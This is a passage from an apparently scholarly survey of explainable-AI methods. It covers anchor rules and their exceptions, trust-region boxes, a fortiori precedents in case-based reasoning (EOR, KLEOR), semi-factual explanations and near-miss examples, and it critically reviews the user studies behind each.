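Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. To test simulatability, they had the students predict a model's outputs on new inputs. Two tasks used tables, one about income and one about whether released prisoners would be arrested again. Students saw ten predictions without explanations, then one explanation, then a second. After each of these three rounds, they predicted the model's output for ten random cases. Each student had anchors for one table and LIME's feature weights for the other. In two other tasks, students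 predicted a model's answers to questions about a picture, with 20 questions before the explanation and 20 after.

Students were told to predict only when very confident, and they could answer "I don't know". The table gives the share of their predictions that were correct, followed in brackets by the share of cases for which they made a prediction.

| Explanations seen | Income | Rearrest | Picture 1 | Picture 2 |
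|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% (79.6%) | 83.1% (63.5%) | 61.5% (39.8%) | 68.4% (30.8%) |
| One from LIME | 68.3% (89.2%) | 98.1% (55.4%) | 57.5% (71.5%) | 76.3% (54.2%) |
| One anchor | 100% (43.1%) | 97.8% (24.6%) | 93.0% (31.9%) | 98.9% (27.3%) |
| Two from LIME | 89.9% (78.5%) | 72.9% (63.1%) | – | – |
| Two anchors | 87.4% (62.3%) | 95.8% (45.4%) | – | – |

Students with one anchor were rarely wrong. They were also faster, taking 13 seconds per prediction on the income task, compared with 28.5 with LIME. Of the 26 students, 21 preferred anchors. The benefit was clearest for the pictures. Compared with having no explanation, students with LIME were much more willing to answer questions about the first picture but were right slightly less often.

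The results on the tabular tasks are more mixed than the paper's summary of them. Multiplying the two percentages gives roughly the share of all cases that students predicted correctly. After two explanations on the income task, this was about 71% with LIME and 54% with anchors, while wrong predictions made up about 8% of cases in both groups, so LIME was better on that task. On the rearrest task, students who saw one LIME explanation made predictions for more than twice as many cases as those who saw one anchor, and were equally reliable, but a second LIME explanation made them much less accurate. Students' predictions were more consistently reliable with anchors, mostly because anchors led them to abstain.

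The study supports the claim that people can tell when a rule applies, but it can't show whether they would have noticed the cases the rule gets wrong. It also did not compare rules with and without exceptions, so it can't show whether a list of exceptions would have helped.

### Explaining and overgeneralising

There is a psychological reason to expect that it might. In *The Hazards of Explanation*, Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013) studied what happens when people try to explain something that has exceptions. They suspected that explaining makes people look for broad patterns, which helps if the pattern always holds but hurts if it has exceptions.

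In the first experiment, 240 people learned to sort ten vehicles into two invented categories, "Dax" and "Kez". Each vehicle had a unique colour, so participants could memorise the answers. Each also had a feature that suited it to a hot or a cold climate. For half of the participants, climate predicted the category perfectly. For the other half, it was wrong for two of the ten vehicles, and those two changed from round to round. After each vehicle, participants learned the right answer and then either explained aloud why the vehicle might belong to that category or said whatever they were thinking. They continued until they sorted all ten correctly or had done 15 rounds.

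When the pattern had exceptions, 52% of those who explained never got all ten right, compared with 25% of those who only thought aloud. When it had none, the explainers were slightly faster, though the difference was not statistically significant. In tests afterwards, the explainers knew the climate features better and the colours worse, whether or not the pattern had exceptions.

The second experiment had 164 participants, who learned which of ten people often gave to charity. Age and personality predicted this, either perfectly or with two exceptions each. The comparison group expected to explain the behaviour later, which controls for the belief that an explanation exists. Again, explaining increased errors when there were exceptions (a medium-sized effect, 0.54 standard deviations) and made no significant difference when there were none. Explainers did worse on the exceptions in particular,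 and were still doing worse in the fifth and last round. However, the test of whether explaining did more harm on exceptions than on other cases narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.054).

The participants in these experiments produced explanations, while a loan applicant reads one. They were also learning categories rather than a model's behaviour. If reading a rule has a similar effect, people who see "income above 40, debt at most 40" will pay less attention to how individual applicants differ.

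The experiments also give reason to doubt that showing exceptions is enough. Everyone in the unreliable conditions saw the exceptions repeatedly, with the correct answer each time, and the explainers still held on to the pattern. An interface probably has to mark exceptions as failures of the rule and point out what they have in common. Williams and colleagues mention research in which explaining an anomaly led people to find a new regularity, and later studies found that explaining can help people revise a belief if the counterevidence is strong enough. Williams and colleagues also note that ignoring exceptions is sometimes sensible, because a few odd cases can distract learners from a pattern that is noisy but real.

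### Exceptions among artificial inputs

The main weakness of Anchors is that it measures precision on made-up inputs. In the loan example, income, debt and default were independent. Suppose instead that lenders cut off people who default, so defaulters tend to owe little. The overall default rate is still 4%, but it is 7% among applicants who earn more than 40 and owe at most 40. Anchors fixes income and debt, takes the default entry from a random record, and so finds a default 4% of the time. It reports a precision of 96%, but the rule is correct for only 93% of the real applicants it covers and should have failed the test.

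The film review shows how much the choice of artificial inputs can matter. Seldon ran the method five times on the same review and the same classifier, changing only the way it replaced words:

| Replacement for the altered words | Rule for "negative" | Precision | Exceptions listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| a placeholder for an unknown word | flashy | 99% | 1 |
| similar words | exercise, vapid | 99% | 2 |
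| only very similar words | exercise, flashy | 100% | 1 |
| a language model's suggestions, all at once | exercise, flashy, opaque | 95% | 7 |
| a language model's suggestions, one at a time | flashy, exercise, vapid | 96% | 0 |

Under the first rule, any review containing "flashy" is negative. The classifier adds up a weight for each word, so enough praise would make a "flashy" review positive, but placeholders contain no praise. The only exception in that run is a string of placeholders with a few words left over, so readers can't learn much from it. The third rule has an exception even though its precision rounds to 100%. The fifth has no listed exceptions despite a precision of 96%, so an empty list doesn't mean that a rule never fails.

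The problem is more obvious with images. Anchors keeps some patches of a photograph and superimposes another picture on the rest. Ribeiro and colleagues call the resulting distribution of images "quite unrealistic" and some of the results "admittedly bizarre", such as beagles under water or with human bodies. But they learn from these pictures that the network doesn't need legs or dry land to recognise a beagle. *GANchors* (2019) proposes filling in the missing parts with a generative model, so that the altered images look more like the training data.

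A model's behaviour on strange inputs may also be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) found that common classifiers for tables and images are badly calibrated on the kinds of altered inputs that explanation methods use, meaning their stated confidence does not match how often they are right. Some exceptions to a rule may therefore reflect the model's erratic response to nonsensical inputs.

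Ribeiro and colleagues also checked their anchors on real test records from three tabular datasets, with three models each, and the results are somewhat reassuring. Average precision ranged from 93.4% to 99.7% and fell below 95% in only two of the nine combinations. But these are averages over many rules, so individual rules may have done much worse.

*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) examines how to sample inputs for local linear explanations. Drawing each feature independently breaks the relationships between features and produces many implausible records. Generators that preserved the correlations did better, but still produced negative values for census quantities that can't be negative. The paper does not treat implausible inputs as errors in themselves, since someone testing a model's robustness may want them. The inputs need to match the purpose of the explanation. By this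 standard, a loan applicant should see exceptions drawn from real applicants, while an engineer may learn more from artificial ones.

Finding real exceptions is easy in principle, since it only requires applying the rule to stored records and listing those where the model's prediction differs from the rule's. But many rules cover few records. For the neural network that predicted rearrest, the average anchor covered 1.1% of the test set, or 11 people in a thousand. If such a rule has a true precision of 95%, those 11 people will include no exceptions more than half the time.

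Comparing rules with each other can also reveal exceptions. If one anchor implies "approve", another implies "refuse" and both apply to the same input, that input must be an exception to at least one of them. Ribeiro and colleagues thought this was unlikely and suggested alerting the user if it happened. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) repeated their experiments on the three tables with four kinds of model, generated an anchor for every validation record and looked for contradictory overlaps. It found them for every dataset and model, with the lowest percentage for random forests and the highest for logistic regression.

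### Drawing a region instead

A designer could also avoid exceptions by describing a region in which the explanation never fails. One example is the box that Dhurandhar and colleagues look for, which they call a trust region. If *g* is the model's score and *e* the score that the explanation gives, the box's half-width is the largest *w* such that

$$1-|g(z)-e(z)|\ \ge\ \theta \quad\text{for every } z \text{ with } |z_j-x_j|\le w \text{ in every feature } j.$$

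The left-hand side is the explanation's fidelity at *z*, and their main experiments used θ = 0.75. In the loan model, suppose the explanation is simply "approve" and the default entry stays fixed. The largest box around (50, 20) then has a half-width of 13⅓, so it contains incomes from 36⅔ to 63⅓ and debts from 6⅔ to 33⅓. Its corner with the lowest income and the highest debt lies exactly on the decision boundary.

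The program finds the box by trial and error, sampling points in a box and querying the model at each one. If the explanation is good enough at all of them, the program tries a larger box. Otherwise, it tries a smaller one. Besides uniform sampling, Dhurandhar and colleagues offer a strategy that spreads out a few starting points, samples around each and concentrates on those with the lowest fidelity nearby. This strategy is more efficient when there are thousands of features.

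The certificate is still only probabilistic. A set of 1,000 uniform samples will almost certainly include a failure if the explanation fails in 1% of the box, but will miss it about nine times in ten if the explanation fails in only 0.01%. In a test with ten features where the correct half-width was 0.1, the adaptive strategy reported 0.142 after 10 queries per box and 0.1 after 10,000.

On a dataset of credit applications with 23 features, the boxes for LIME were typically larger than those for SHAP. SHAP usually matched the model exactly at the input but became inaccurate closer to it, while LIME was less exact but met the accuracy standard over a wider area. For one applicant, LIME failed the standard even at the input. Explanations recomputed for other applicants inside a box shared 85% of their top five features with the original, modestly more than the 77% for applicants outside.

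*Interpretable Regional Descriptors* (Dandl, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2023) uses the box itself as the explanation. The method looks for the largest box around an input in which every prediction stays the same or close enough, with a separate range for each feature. In the paper's example, a 22-year-old woman asks for €4,000 to buy a car, and a model rates her as a moderate risk. Her box includes both sexes and every level of savings, but only ages 19 to 22, loans from €4,000 to €5,389 and people who rent. Each combination of values inside the box gives a semi-factual, such as "even if you had moderate savings, you would still be a moderate risk".

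The edges of such a box are easy to misread. If only the woman's age changed, she would remain a moderate risk at any age up to 75. The box stops at 22 because it has to hold for every combination of values in its ranges. Boxes for the loan model are easy to misread too, because the model's boundary slopes. "Income at least 40, debt at most 40, no recent default" is a box without exceptions, and so is "income at least 45, debt at most 50, no recent default". The model also approves an applicant with income 60 and debt 70, who is outside both boxes.

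Anchors can produce boxes too, but it either leaves a feature completely free or fixes it to the input's own value or a predefined range. Dandl and colleagues adapted three methods that can adjust the ranges and compared them with Anchors, set to 100% precision, on six datasets. All three had better coverage and precision, and they queried the model an average of 184 times, compared with about 26,000 for Anchors. However, 100% precision is a stricter standard than Anchors was designed for. The other methods' boxes also contained exceptions. Testing the boxes on new samples and adjusting their edges improved every method, but took an average of 57,000 more queries.

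The demand for 100% precision has a theoretical justification. Günther and colleagues proved that perfect rules, unlike imperfect ones, are informative about a decision tree no matter how deep it is. But sampling can't establish that a rule is perfect. Even after 300 samples without an exception, a 1% failure rate is still just about plausible.

Both evaluations were computational, so it is unknown whether people understand these boxes better than rules. A box with 23 ranges is harder to read than a rule with two conditions. But both searches find exceptions and use them only to decide where the box should end. A slightly larger box around the loan applicant at (50, 20) would fail because it would include someone like (36, 34), whom the model refuses. The model would still approve (36, 20) and (50, 34), so a reader shown all three applicants would see that the box ends because of the combination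 of lower income and higher debt.

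## Precedents that lie nearer the boundary than the case in question

The lender could also cite the approved applicants at (36, 20) and (50, 34) to justify approving (50, 20). If they got a loan, someone in a better position certainly should. This is an a fortiori argument.

Cummins and Bridge (2006), in *KLEOR*, illustrate the idea with a conversation in a bar. A woman tells her friend that he is over the legal limit for driving. To convince him, she needs to cite a similar person who drank less and was still over the limit. To convince him that he was under the limit, she would cite someone who was under it despite having drunk more, eaten less or weighed less.

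### Why the nearest neighbour can be a weak precedent

Case-based systems predict an outcome by looking up similar past cases, so they always have real precedents to show. The obvious one to show is the nearest neighbour, the most similar past case with the same outcome. Suppose the nearest neighbour of the applicant at (50, 20) is the typical customer at (55, 18). That customer earns more and owes less, so the model could approve the customer and still refuse the applicant.

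An approved customer at (48, 30) makes a better precedent. If a higher income and a lower debt never count against anyone, this approval guarantees a loan to everyone who earns at least 48, owes at most 30 and has no recent default. A user who knows in which direction each feature works can therefore tell which customers the precedent covers.

That direction isn't always obvious. Nugent and Cunningham (2005) point out in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems* that blood alcohol rises for a while after someone stops drinking and then falls. Suppose the woman in the bar cites a man who stopped drinking an hour before her friend did. This is a strong precedent if both men are past the peak, because the other man has had longer to sober up, but a weak one if both are still absorbing alcohol.

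### Choosing the precedent with an expert's help

Doyle, Cunningham and colleagues (2004), in *Explanation oriented retrieval*, proposed selecting cases that lie between the query (the case that needs explaining) and the decision boundary. Their method, Explanation Oriented Retrieval or EOR, first predicts the query's class *c*. It then gives every past case *X* of that class a score for how well it would explain the prediction for the query *Q*:

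$$\mathrm{Exp}(X,Q,c)=\frac{\sum_a w_a\,\exp_a(X_a,Q_a,c)}{\sum_a w_a}.$$

Here *w<sub>a</sub>* is the weight of attribute *a*, and exp<sub>a</sub> is a curve (not the exponential function) that a domain expert draws for that attribute and class. When the prediction is "over the limit", the curve for units of alcohol is low for people who drank more than the person in the query and high for people who drank less. Among those who drank less, it falls gradually as the difference grows, because someone who drank very little is not a convincing comparison.

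Cummins and Bridge report that an expert preferred EOR's case to the nearest neighbour in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, the nearest neighbour was identical to the query, which made it the best possible precedent. The result fits the theory well, but it comes from only one expert.

EOR also takes a lot of work to set up because it needs a separate curve for each attribute and class, so five attributes and two classes require ten curves. In their survey of the field, *"Even if" Explanations*, Aryal and Keane (2023) mention a user test in which the developers had to redefine the curves halfway through to match users' judgements better.

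### Finding the precedent from similarity alone

KLEOR (Knowledge Lite Explanation Oriented Retrieval) uses only the classifier's existing similarity measure, so it needs no such curves. For a numerical attribute, the similarity of two cases is one minus the ratio of their difference to the attribute's range. The overall similarity is a weighted average over the attributes.

The program starts by finding the nearest miss, which is the case most similar to the query among those of a different class. The decision boundary should lie between the query and the nearest miss, so the program looks for a precedent there. Cummins and Bridge tried three definitions of "between". To compare them, suppose the lender has the records below, none with a recent default. If income and debt have equal ranges and weights, we can measure distance by adding the two differences.

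| Record (income, debt) | Outcome | Distance from query (50, 20) | Distance from nearest miss | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (46, 56) | refused | 40 | 0 | nearest miss |
| (66, 58) | approved | 54 | 22 | chosen by Sim-Miss |
| (58, 44) | approved | 32 | 24 | chosen by Global-Sim |
| (48, 30) | approved | 12 | 28 | chosen by Attr-Sim |
| (55, 18) | approved | 7 | 47 | nearest neighbour |

Sim-Miss takes the approved record most similar to the nearest miss. Here that record is (66, 58), and the applicant could fairly object that this person earns far more. Sim-Miss works well when the boundary divides the cases neatly in two and many records lie near it. If one class curves around the other or occupies several separate areas, the chosen case may lie beyond the nearest miss.

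Global-Sim avoids this by requiring the precedent to be more similar to the query than the nearest miss is. This rules out (66, 58), which is 54 away, while the nearest miss is 40 away. The program chooses (58, 44) instead, but this person also earns more than the applicant. Overall similarity allows a good match on debt to make up for a bad one on income.

Attr-Sim therefore checks each attribute separately. It counts the attributes on which a record is closer to the query than the nearest miss is, takes the record with the highest count and breaks ties by similarity to the nearest miss. The record (58, 44) is closer on debt but not on income, where it is 8 away and the nearest miss is 4 away. The record (48, 30) is closer on both. It is the precedent the lender needs because this person earned less, owed more and still got the loan.

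Cummins and Bridge describe the Attr-Sim condition as requiring a value between the query's and the nearest miss's. Their formula is looser because it ignores the direction of the difference, so an income of 52 would also pass, although it makes the precedent weaker.

The nearest miss can be in the wrong place. The classifier in their experiments took a similarity-weighted vote among the three most similar cases. If a drinker's closest match was under the limit but the next two were over it, those two could outvote the closest. The nearest miss then lies among people who were over the limit, and searching in its direction may lead away from the boundary.

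All three variants therefore use the nearest miss that lies over the boundary. This is the case most similar to the query among those that belong to another class and are farther than the query from the query's nearest neighbour in its own class. In the loan example, (46, 56) qualifies because it is 47 away from (55, 18), while the query is only 7 away. Cummins and Bridge also considered deleting stored cases whose class differs from that of most of their neighbours, but this could remove correct records of unusual people.

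### The test with pub customers

The data came from Dublin pubs on one evening in February 2005 and include the weight, sex, hours of drinking, units consumed, last meal and breathalyser reading of 127 people. Cummins and Bridge repeatedly split these people into 85 past cases and 42 queries, for 4,200 queries in all. When a method found no suitable precedent, it used the nearest neighbour instead.

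They then asked 30 staff and students in their department which of two precedents better convinced them of a prediction. Each person made six comparisons, one for every pair of methods, so each method appeared 90 times. In 12 of the 180 comparisons, the person had no preference.

| Method | Preferred | Rejected | Fell back on nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sim-Miss | 61 | 24 | 20% |
| Attr-Sim | 57 | 27 | 24% |
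| Global-Sim | 36 | 47 | 41% |
| EOR | 14 | 70 | 5% |

The simplest variant, Sim-Miss, did at least as well as the most refined one, Attr-Sim. They tied head to head at 14 wins each, and Sim-Miss beat EOR by 27 to 2. Sixteen of the participants already knew the idea behind the research, but this probably doesn't explain the result, since the other 14 ranked the methods in the same order.

EOR did surprisingly poorly, given the expert's earlier verdict. Cummins and Bridge suspect that the hand-made curves were wrong for this domain. They also treated any two different meals as equally dissimilar, so "none" was no closer to "snack" than to "full meal", and they think this may have hurt EOR and Attr-Sim in particular. EOR and each KLEOR variant chose the same case for only 4% to 6% of queries, even though they all aim to find a case nearer the boundary.

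The experiment compared ways of choosing a marginal case. It did not test marginal cases against nearest neighbours, because Cummins and Bridge excluded every query for which a method had fallen back on the nearest neighbour. This exclusion favours Global-Sim, which found no precedent of its own for two in five queries.

### Persuasion without the boundary

Every prediction in the comparisons was correct, so a more convincing precedent was always better, but this does not hold when the prediction is wrong. Cummins and Bridge say their aim is justification, by which they mean convincing the user that the system is right. They also recognise that showing a single precedent from the winning side can make a close vote look secure. For example, if two neighbours with a similarity of 0.4 each vote "over the limit" and one with a similarity of 0.75 votes "under", "over" wins by only 0.8 to 0.75.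 They suggest showing precedents for both outcomes when the vote is close. Separate experiments test whether examples help people catch wrong predictions.

Marginal cases are also more likely than others to contain mistakes. If someone misreported how much they drank, their record may end up close to the boundary or on the wrong side of it, which is where KLEOR searches for precedents. One remedy is to choose the eligible case closest to the query instead of the one closest to the nearest miss, though this weakens the argument.

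Even a correct precedent for a correct prediction doesn't show where the prediction would change. The applicant at (50, 20) learns from (48, 30) that a debt of 30 is acceptable, but not that the limit at their own income is 60. The simplest remedy is to show the nearest miss as well. KLEOR has already found it, so no further search is needed, and Poché and colleagues argue that such a pair gives a good sense of the boundary. In the loan example, the approved (48, 30) and the refused (46, 56) suggest that the debt limit at an income of about 47 is somewhere between 30 and 56, and the true limit is 54. But because the two people also differ in income, the applicant can't be sure that debt explains the different decisions.

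Another response is to add text on which features count for or against the prediction. The person in an "over the limit" precedent may have drunk less and weighed more than the driver, which strengthens the case that the driver is over the limit, but also eaten less, which weakens it. A reader who doesn't know how food affects blood alcohol could draw the wrong conclusion. Nugent and Cunningham's system therefore fits a local linear model to the outputs of the model being explained, much as LIME did 11 years later. The sign of each coefficient shows the direction of that feature's local effect, and its size determines how much weight the feature gets when the system searches for a real case to show.

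Nugent, Doyle and Cunningham (2009), in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, use local logistic regression for the same purpose. Their program chooses the neighbour to which the local model gives the least certain probability of the predicted class, and explains what the differences between the two cases imply. According to Aryal and Keane, people found these explanations more satisfying than nearest neighbours and had more confidence in them. This supports the expert's preference for marginal cases, although greater confidence is only an advantage when the prediction is reliable.

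Doyle's doctoral thesis, *A Knowledge-Light Mechanism for Explanation in Case-Based Reasoning*, describes the use of one such system for children with bronchiolitis, a viral infection, at a medical centre in California. The text beside each precedent could also mention ways in which the case was a poor match. Doyle, Cunningham and Walsh (2006), in *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Explanation in a CBR System*, add that the system displayed an estimate of its confidence, which directly addresses the problem of close votes.

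Researchers in AI and law present precedents as part of a dispute. In *Model- and data-agnostic justifications with A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation*, Peters, Bex and Prakken (2023) justify a model's classification with a graph of an argument game about the case.

### From precedents to "even if"

An a fortiori case is a semi-factual, or "even if" example, taken from past records. Aryal and Keane trace the idea from EOR and KLEOR to work by Kenny and Keane in 2021, which introduced the newer name, "semi-factual", and used a generative model to create such cases for images. A generated semi-factual shows what the model predicts for an imaginary case, so it describes the model more directly than a precedent, which records what happened to a real person. But it lacks the authority of a real measurement, such as a breathalyser reading.

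Researchers have not agreed on what makes a good semi-factual. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) notes that there is still no universally accepted formal definition. Aryal and Keane compared five methods on seven datasets, and the ranking depended on the measure. Their own baseline looks for a case of the same class that differs from the query as much as possible in one feature and little in the others. This baseline found the cases farthest from the query, but in three datasets all of them differed from it in three or more features. KLEOR's cases were closer to the boundary.

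Psychological research gives a reason to word these explanations carefully. In an experiment by McCloy and Byrne that Aryal and Keane describe, people read about Philip, who has an allergic reaction after eating an ice-cream sundae. They judged his choice to be more of a cause if they read that he would have been fine *if only* he had chosen something else, and less of a cause if they read that he would have reacted *even if* he had chosen the banana split.

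This could mislead the loan applicant. "Even if you owed 59, you would still get the loan" is true at an income of 50, but it makes debt sound unimportant, even though a debt of 61 would mean refusal. A semi-factual close to the boundary best shows how far the prediction extends, but it may also give the strongest impression that the feature doesn't matter. Showing a refused applicant next to it would correct that impression.

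### What users prefer and what they understand

Kenny and Huang (2023), in *The Utility of "Even if..." Semifactual Explanation to Optimise Positive Outcomes*, argue that semi-factuals are best suited to explaining positive outcomes. A successful applicant who learns that half the down payment would have been enough can keep some money, whereas telling a rejected applicant that they would have failed even with twice the savings can make their situation seem hopeless. Their method, S-GEN, searches for the change that benefits the user most. It also checks that small variations on the new case get the same prediction, which makes the advice safer but keeps it away from the boundary.

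They showed 15 people three accepted and three rejected loans and asked them to rate the usefulness of both kinds of explanation from 1 to 5. On average, participants rated semi-factuals higher for accepted loans (3.60 against 2.33) and counterfactuals higher for rejected loans (4.53 against 2.6). The participants decided for themselves what "useful" meant, and they seem to have rated explanations by what an applicant could do with them. A counterfactual for an accepted loan gives the applicant no reason to act, but it shows where approval ends.

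Aryal and Keane (2026), in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, return to the idea of adding a reason. In their example, Mark has a credit score of 550 and gets a loan of $20,000. From the usual semi-factual, he would learn that he could have borrowed $65,000. Their method adds that this is because his credit score is good enough. To find the reason, the program increases the loan in ten steps and measures each feature's contribution to the prediction at every step. The loan amount counts less and less in favour of approval, and the program names the feature whose contribution rises most steadily. The reason is useful because Mark can see from it that the offer may not apply to a friend with a worse score.

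In one test, 15 people chose the version with a reason 69% of the time for accepted loans and 80% for rejected ones. The study didn't include a version with an irrelevant reason, so people may prefer any explanation that gives a reason, even an irrelevant one. In a second test, 15 other people saw pairs of semi-factuals without reasons and chose the one the method scored as better 69% and 81% of the time. Aryal and Keane suggest that people may sense a hidden factor at work. But the better-scoring explanations also changed the feature more, and a bigger change is more impressive on its own. Neither test asked people to predict anything.

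*Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin, Jeromela and Dusparic, 2024) did test simulatability. The model was an agent trained by trial and error to move around a small grid, cut down obstacles and shoot a dragon. Each of 90 participants saw nine situations with semi-factuals that explained why the agent had not chopped or fired. They then predicted the agent's next action in new situations, without explanations.

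Three groups of participants each saw semi-factuals from a different method. The group that saw S-GEN's predicted the agent's actions correctly 68.62% of the time. The other two groups scored 75.00% and 77.58% with explanations from two methods that Gajcin and colleagues had developed for agents that act over time, one that varies the agent's past actions and one that varies its future actions. The differences between the groups in accuracy and in satisfaction ratings were not statistically significant. Because every group saw semi-factuals, the experiment can't show whether people would have predicted the agent's actions just as well after watching it without any explanation.

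## Near misses that break one condition of a rule

The approved applicant at (48, 30) and the refused one at (46, 56) differ in both income and debt, so a reader can't be sure which decided the outcome. A near miss is meant to remove this doubt. Unlike an a fortiori precedent, it belongs to a different class from the case it resembles, and ideally it differs from that case in only one relevant respect.

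The idea comes from Patrick Winston's *Learning Structural Descriptions from Examples* (1970), which describes programs that learned concepts from scenes built with toy blocks. In *Learning*, an MIT lecture from 2010, Winston explains the best-known case, the arch. The program starts from one example, two upright blocks that support a third, and stores it as a network of relations. It can't yet tell which relations matter. The teacher then shows it a similar arrangement in which the uprights no longer support the top block, and labels this "not an arch". Only the support has changed, so the program replaces "supports" with "must support". Next, the teacher pushes the uprights together under the top block and again labels the result "not an arch", and the program adds "must not touch".

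Further examples of arches always widen the program's definition, while near misses always narrow it. From an arch with a red top, the program learns that the top need not be white, and from one with a wedge on top, it learns that the top need not be a brick.

The program learns quickly because each near miss breaks only one condition. If the teacher had removed the support and pushed the uprights together at the same time, the program could not have determined which change mattered. The method therefore depends on a teacher who already knows what an arch is and can choose the right non-arches.

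### Why close comparisons help people

People also find it easier to say how two things differ when they are alike. Gentner and Markman (1994), in *Structural Alignment in Comparison*, gave 32 students a list of 40 word pairs and five minutes to write down one difference for as many pairs as possible, starting with the easiest. Half of the pairs were similar, such as "light bulb" and "candle", and half were dissimilar, such as "light bulb" and "cat". On average, students named a difference for 11.4 of the similar pairs and 5.9 of the dissimilar ones. The similar pairs might have attracted more attention, so in a second experiment they gave each of 48 other students 40 pairs of only one kind. Students with similar pairs still named differences for more of them, an average of 18.4 compared with 13.8 for students with dissimilar pairs.

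Gentner and Markman explain this by structural alignment. To compare two things, people first match up the parts that play the same role, and they most easily notice differences between matched parts. A light bulb and a candle both need a source of energy, so it is easy to see that their sources differ. A light bulb and a cat have few parts to match. In the first experiment, matched differences accounted for almost all of the advantage of similar pairs over dissimilar ones (9.0 against 3.9). Unmatched differences, such as "you read a magazine, but you do not read a kitten", were about equally common for both kinds of pair.

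However, the students could name any difference, and similar pairs also produced a wider variety of answers. A reader who compares an approved applicant with a similar refused one may easily notice a difference that had nothing to do with the decision. An explanation that uses a near miss should therefore control which difference the reader sees, or at least name the one that mattered.

### How GenME finds a near miss

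Rabold, Siebers and Schmid (2021), in *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming*, reverse Winston's roles. Their algorithm, GenME, chooses near misses to show a person what a program has learned. It works with inductive logic programming, a branch of machine learning in which programs learn logical rules from examples and a list of known facts. In the main illustration, the facts give the sex and parents of people in a family of ten, and the learned rule is

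$$\text{grandfather}(A,B)\ \leftarrow\ \text{male}(A),\ \text{parent}(A,C),\ \text{parent}(C,B).$$

A is B's grandfather if A is male and a parent of some C who is a parent of B. Filling in the names gives the local explanation of why Ian is Kate's grandfather: Ian is male, Ian is a parent of Tom, and Tom is a parent of Kate.

GenME first lists everything that falls outside the concept. Ten people form 100 ordered pairs, including each person paired with themselves. The rule holds for four of these pairs, which leaves 96 candidates. GenME then replaces a condition of the rule with its opposite, such as "male" with "female", and looks for candidates that fit the altered rule. Jodie and Kate fit because Jodie is female and a parent of Tom. Jodie is Kate's grandmother, and she fails the rule for "grandfather" only because she is not male.

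The designer has to specify the opposites for GenME, because negating a condition is often too vague. Something that is "not large" could be small or medium. The designer also decides which conditions have to change together. If GenME changed only one of the two "parent" conditions to "child", the altered rule would describe either a man who has a child with B or B's brother. Rabold and colleagues make it change both, which produces B's grandson. That near miss breaks two conditions, although both concern the same relation.

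The degree of a near miss is the number of names that differ from those in the original explanation, where A is Ian, B is Kate and C is Tom. Jodie replaces only Ian, so her degree is 1. Eight of the 96 candidates turn out to be near misses:

| Change to the rule | A | B | C, who links them | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| male → female | Jodie | Kate | Tom | 1 |
| male → female | Jodie | Mat | Tom | 2 |
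| male → female | Lynn | Kate | Charlie | 2 |
| male → female | Lynn | Mat | Charlie | 3 |
| parent → child | Mat | Ian | Tom | 2 |
| parent → child | Mat | Jodie | Tom | 2 |
| parent → child | Mat | Alan | Charlie | 3 |
| parent → child | Mat | Lynn | Charlie | 3 |

Lynn and Jodie are both Kate's grandmothers, but Lynn's degree is 2 because she is related to Kate through Charlie, Kate's mother. Someone who asks about Ian learns more from Jodie's example than from Lynn's, since the rest of the explanation stays the same.

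This ranking matters more when many candidates qualify. Rabold and colleagues also applied GenME to a rule for finding files that a user could delete. The rule selects a file if the same folder contains a newer file of the same type. For each of the two files they tried, 68 of the 80 candidates fitted the altered rule, but only one had a degree of 1.

GenME chooses only from people or files that already exist, so it may find nothing close. It is also slow because, for a single candidate, it may have to try every alternative way to fill in the names in the explanation. With ten people and three names, there are 999 alternatives.

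### What people thought of near misses

Rabold and colleagues asked people online how helpful they found four kinds of explanation: a rule, an example, a near miss and a far miss, which is a non-member that resembles the example less closely than a near miss does. The results come from 73 of the 151 participants. The researchers excluded the other 78 because they had finished in ten minutes or less or had failed an attention check.

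Participants imagined explaining "grandfather" to their friend Kate, who had grown up with different definitions of family relations, and "arch" to a five-year-old son. The near miss for "grandfather" was Jodie, and the far miss was Mat, who is Ian's grandson. The near miss for "arch" had touching pillars, and the far miss had both touching pillars and a differently shaped roof. Participants rated each explanation from 1 to 5 for three purposes.

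| Concept and purpose | Rule | Example | Near miss | Far miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather: the general concept | 4.97 | 4.52 | 2.93 | 2.19 |
| Grandfather: why this case belongs | 4.14 | 4.70 | 2.49 | 2.37 |
| Grandfather: what lies outside | 2.95 | 2.62 | 4.30 | 3.67 |
| Arch: the general concept | 4.45 | 4.70 | 2.70 | 2.36 |
| Arch: why this case belongs | 4.56 | 4.27 | 2.74 | 2.38 |
| Arch: what lies outside | 3.25 | 2.73 | 3.95 | 3.82 |

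Near misses got the highest ratings for showing what lies outside a concept and scored below 3 for everything else. The question itself partly explains those high ratings, because only near misses and far misses showed anything outside the concept. Comparing the two is a better test of whether closeness to the concept matters. Near misses scored clearly higher than far misses for "grandfather", but their small lead for "arch" was not statistically significant.

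Participants also chose the more helpful explanation from every possible pair. They preferred the near miss to the far miss 89% of the time for "grandfather" and 80% for "arch". But they preferred it to the rule or the example only about 6% of the time for "grandfather" and 14% for "arch" (calculated from the overall shares), so few people would want a near miss as their only explanation.

Participants then compared combinations of two explanations. Rabold and colleagues had expected a rule with a near miss to work especially well, but it came second for "grandfather" and fourth for "arch". For "grandfather", people preferred the rule with the example. For "arch", they narrowly preferred the example with the near miss, which got 27% of all choices, compared with 25% for the rule with the example. No combination could have got more than a third. Pictures probably worked better for arches because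 they show at a glance most of what the rule would take two sentences to describe.

The participants gave opinions about what helps, and none of them had to classify a new structure or predict what a program would do. They presumably already knew what a grandfather was, so they were guessing what would help someone else. People may still learn from an explanation they dislike, and we can't tell from this study whether that happens with near misses.

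### When the rule is not the model

In inductive logic programming, the learned rules are the model, so it is certain that Jodie falls outside the learned concept of a grandfather and that her sex is the reason.

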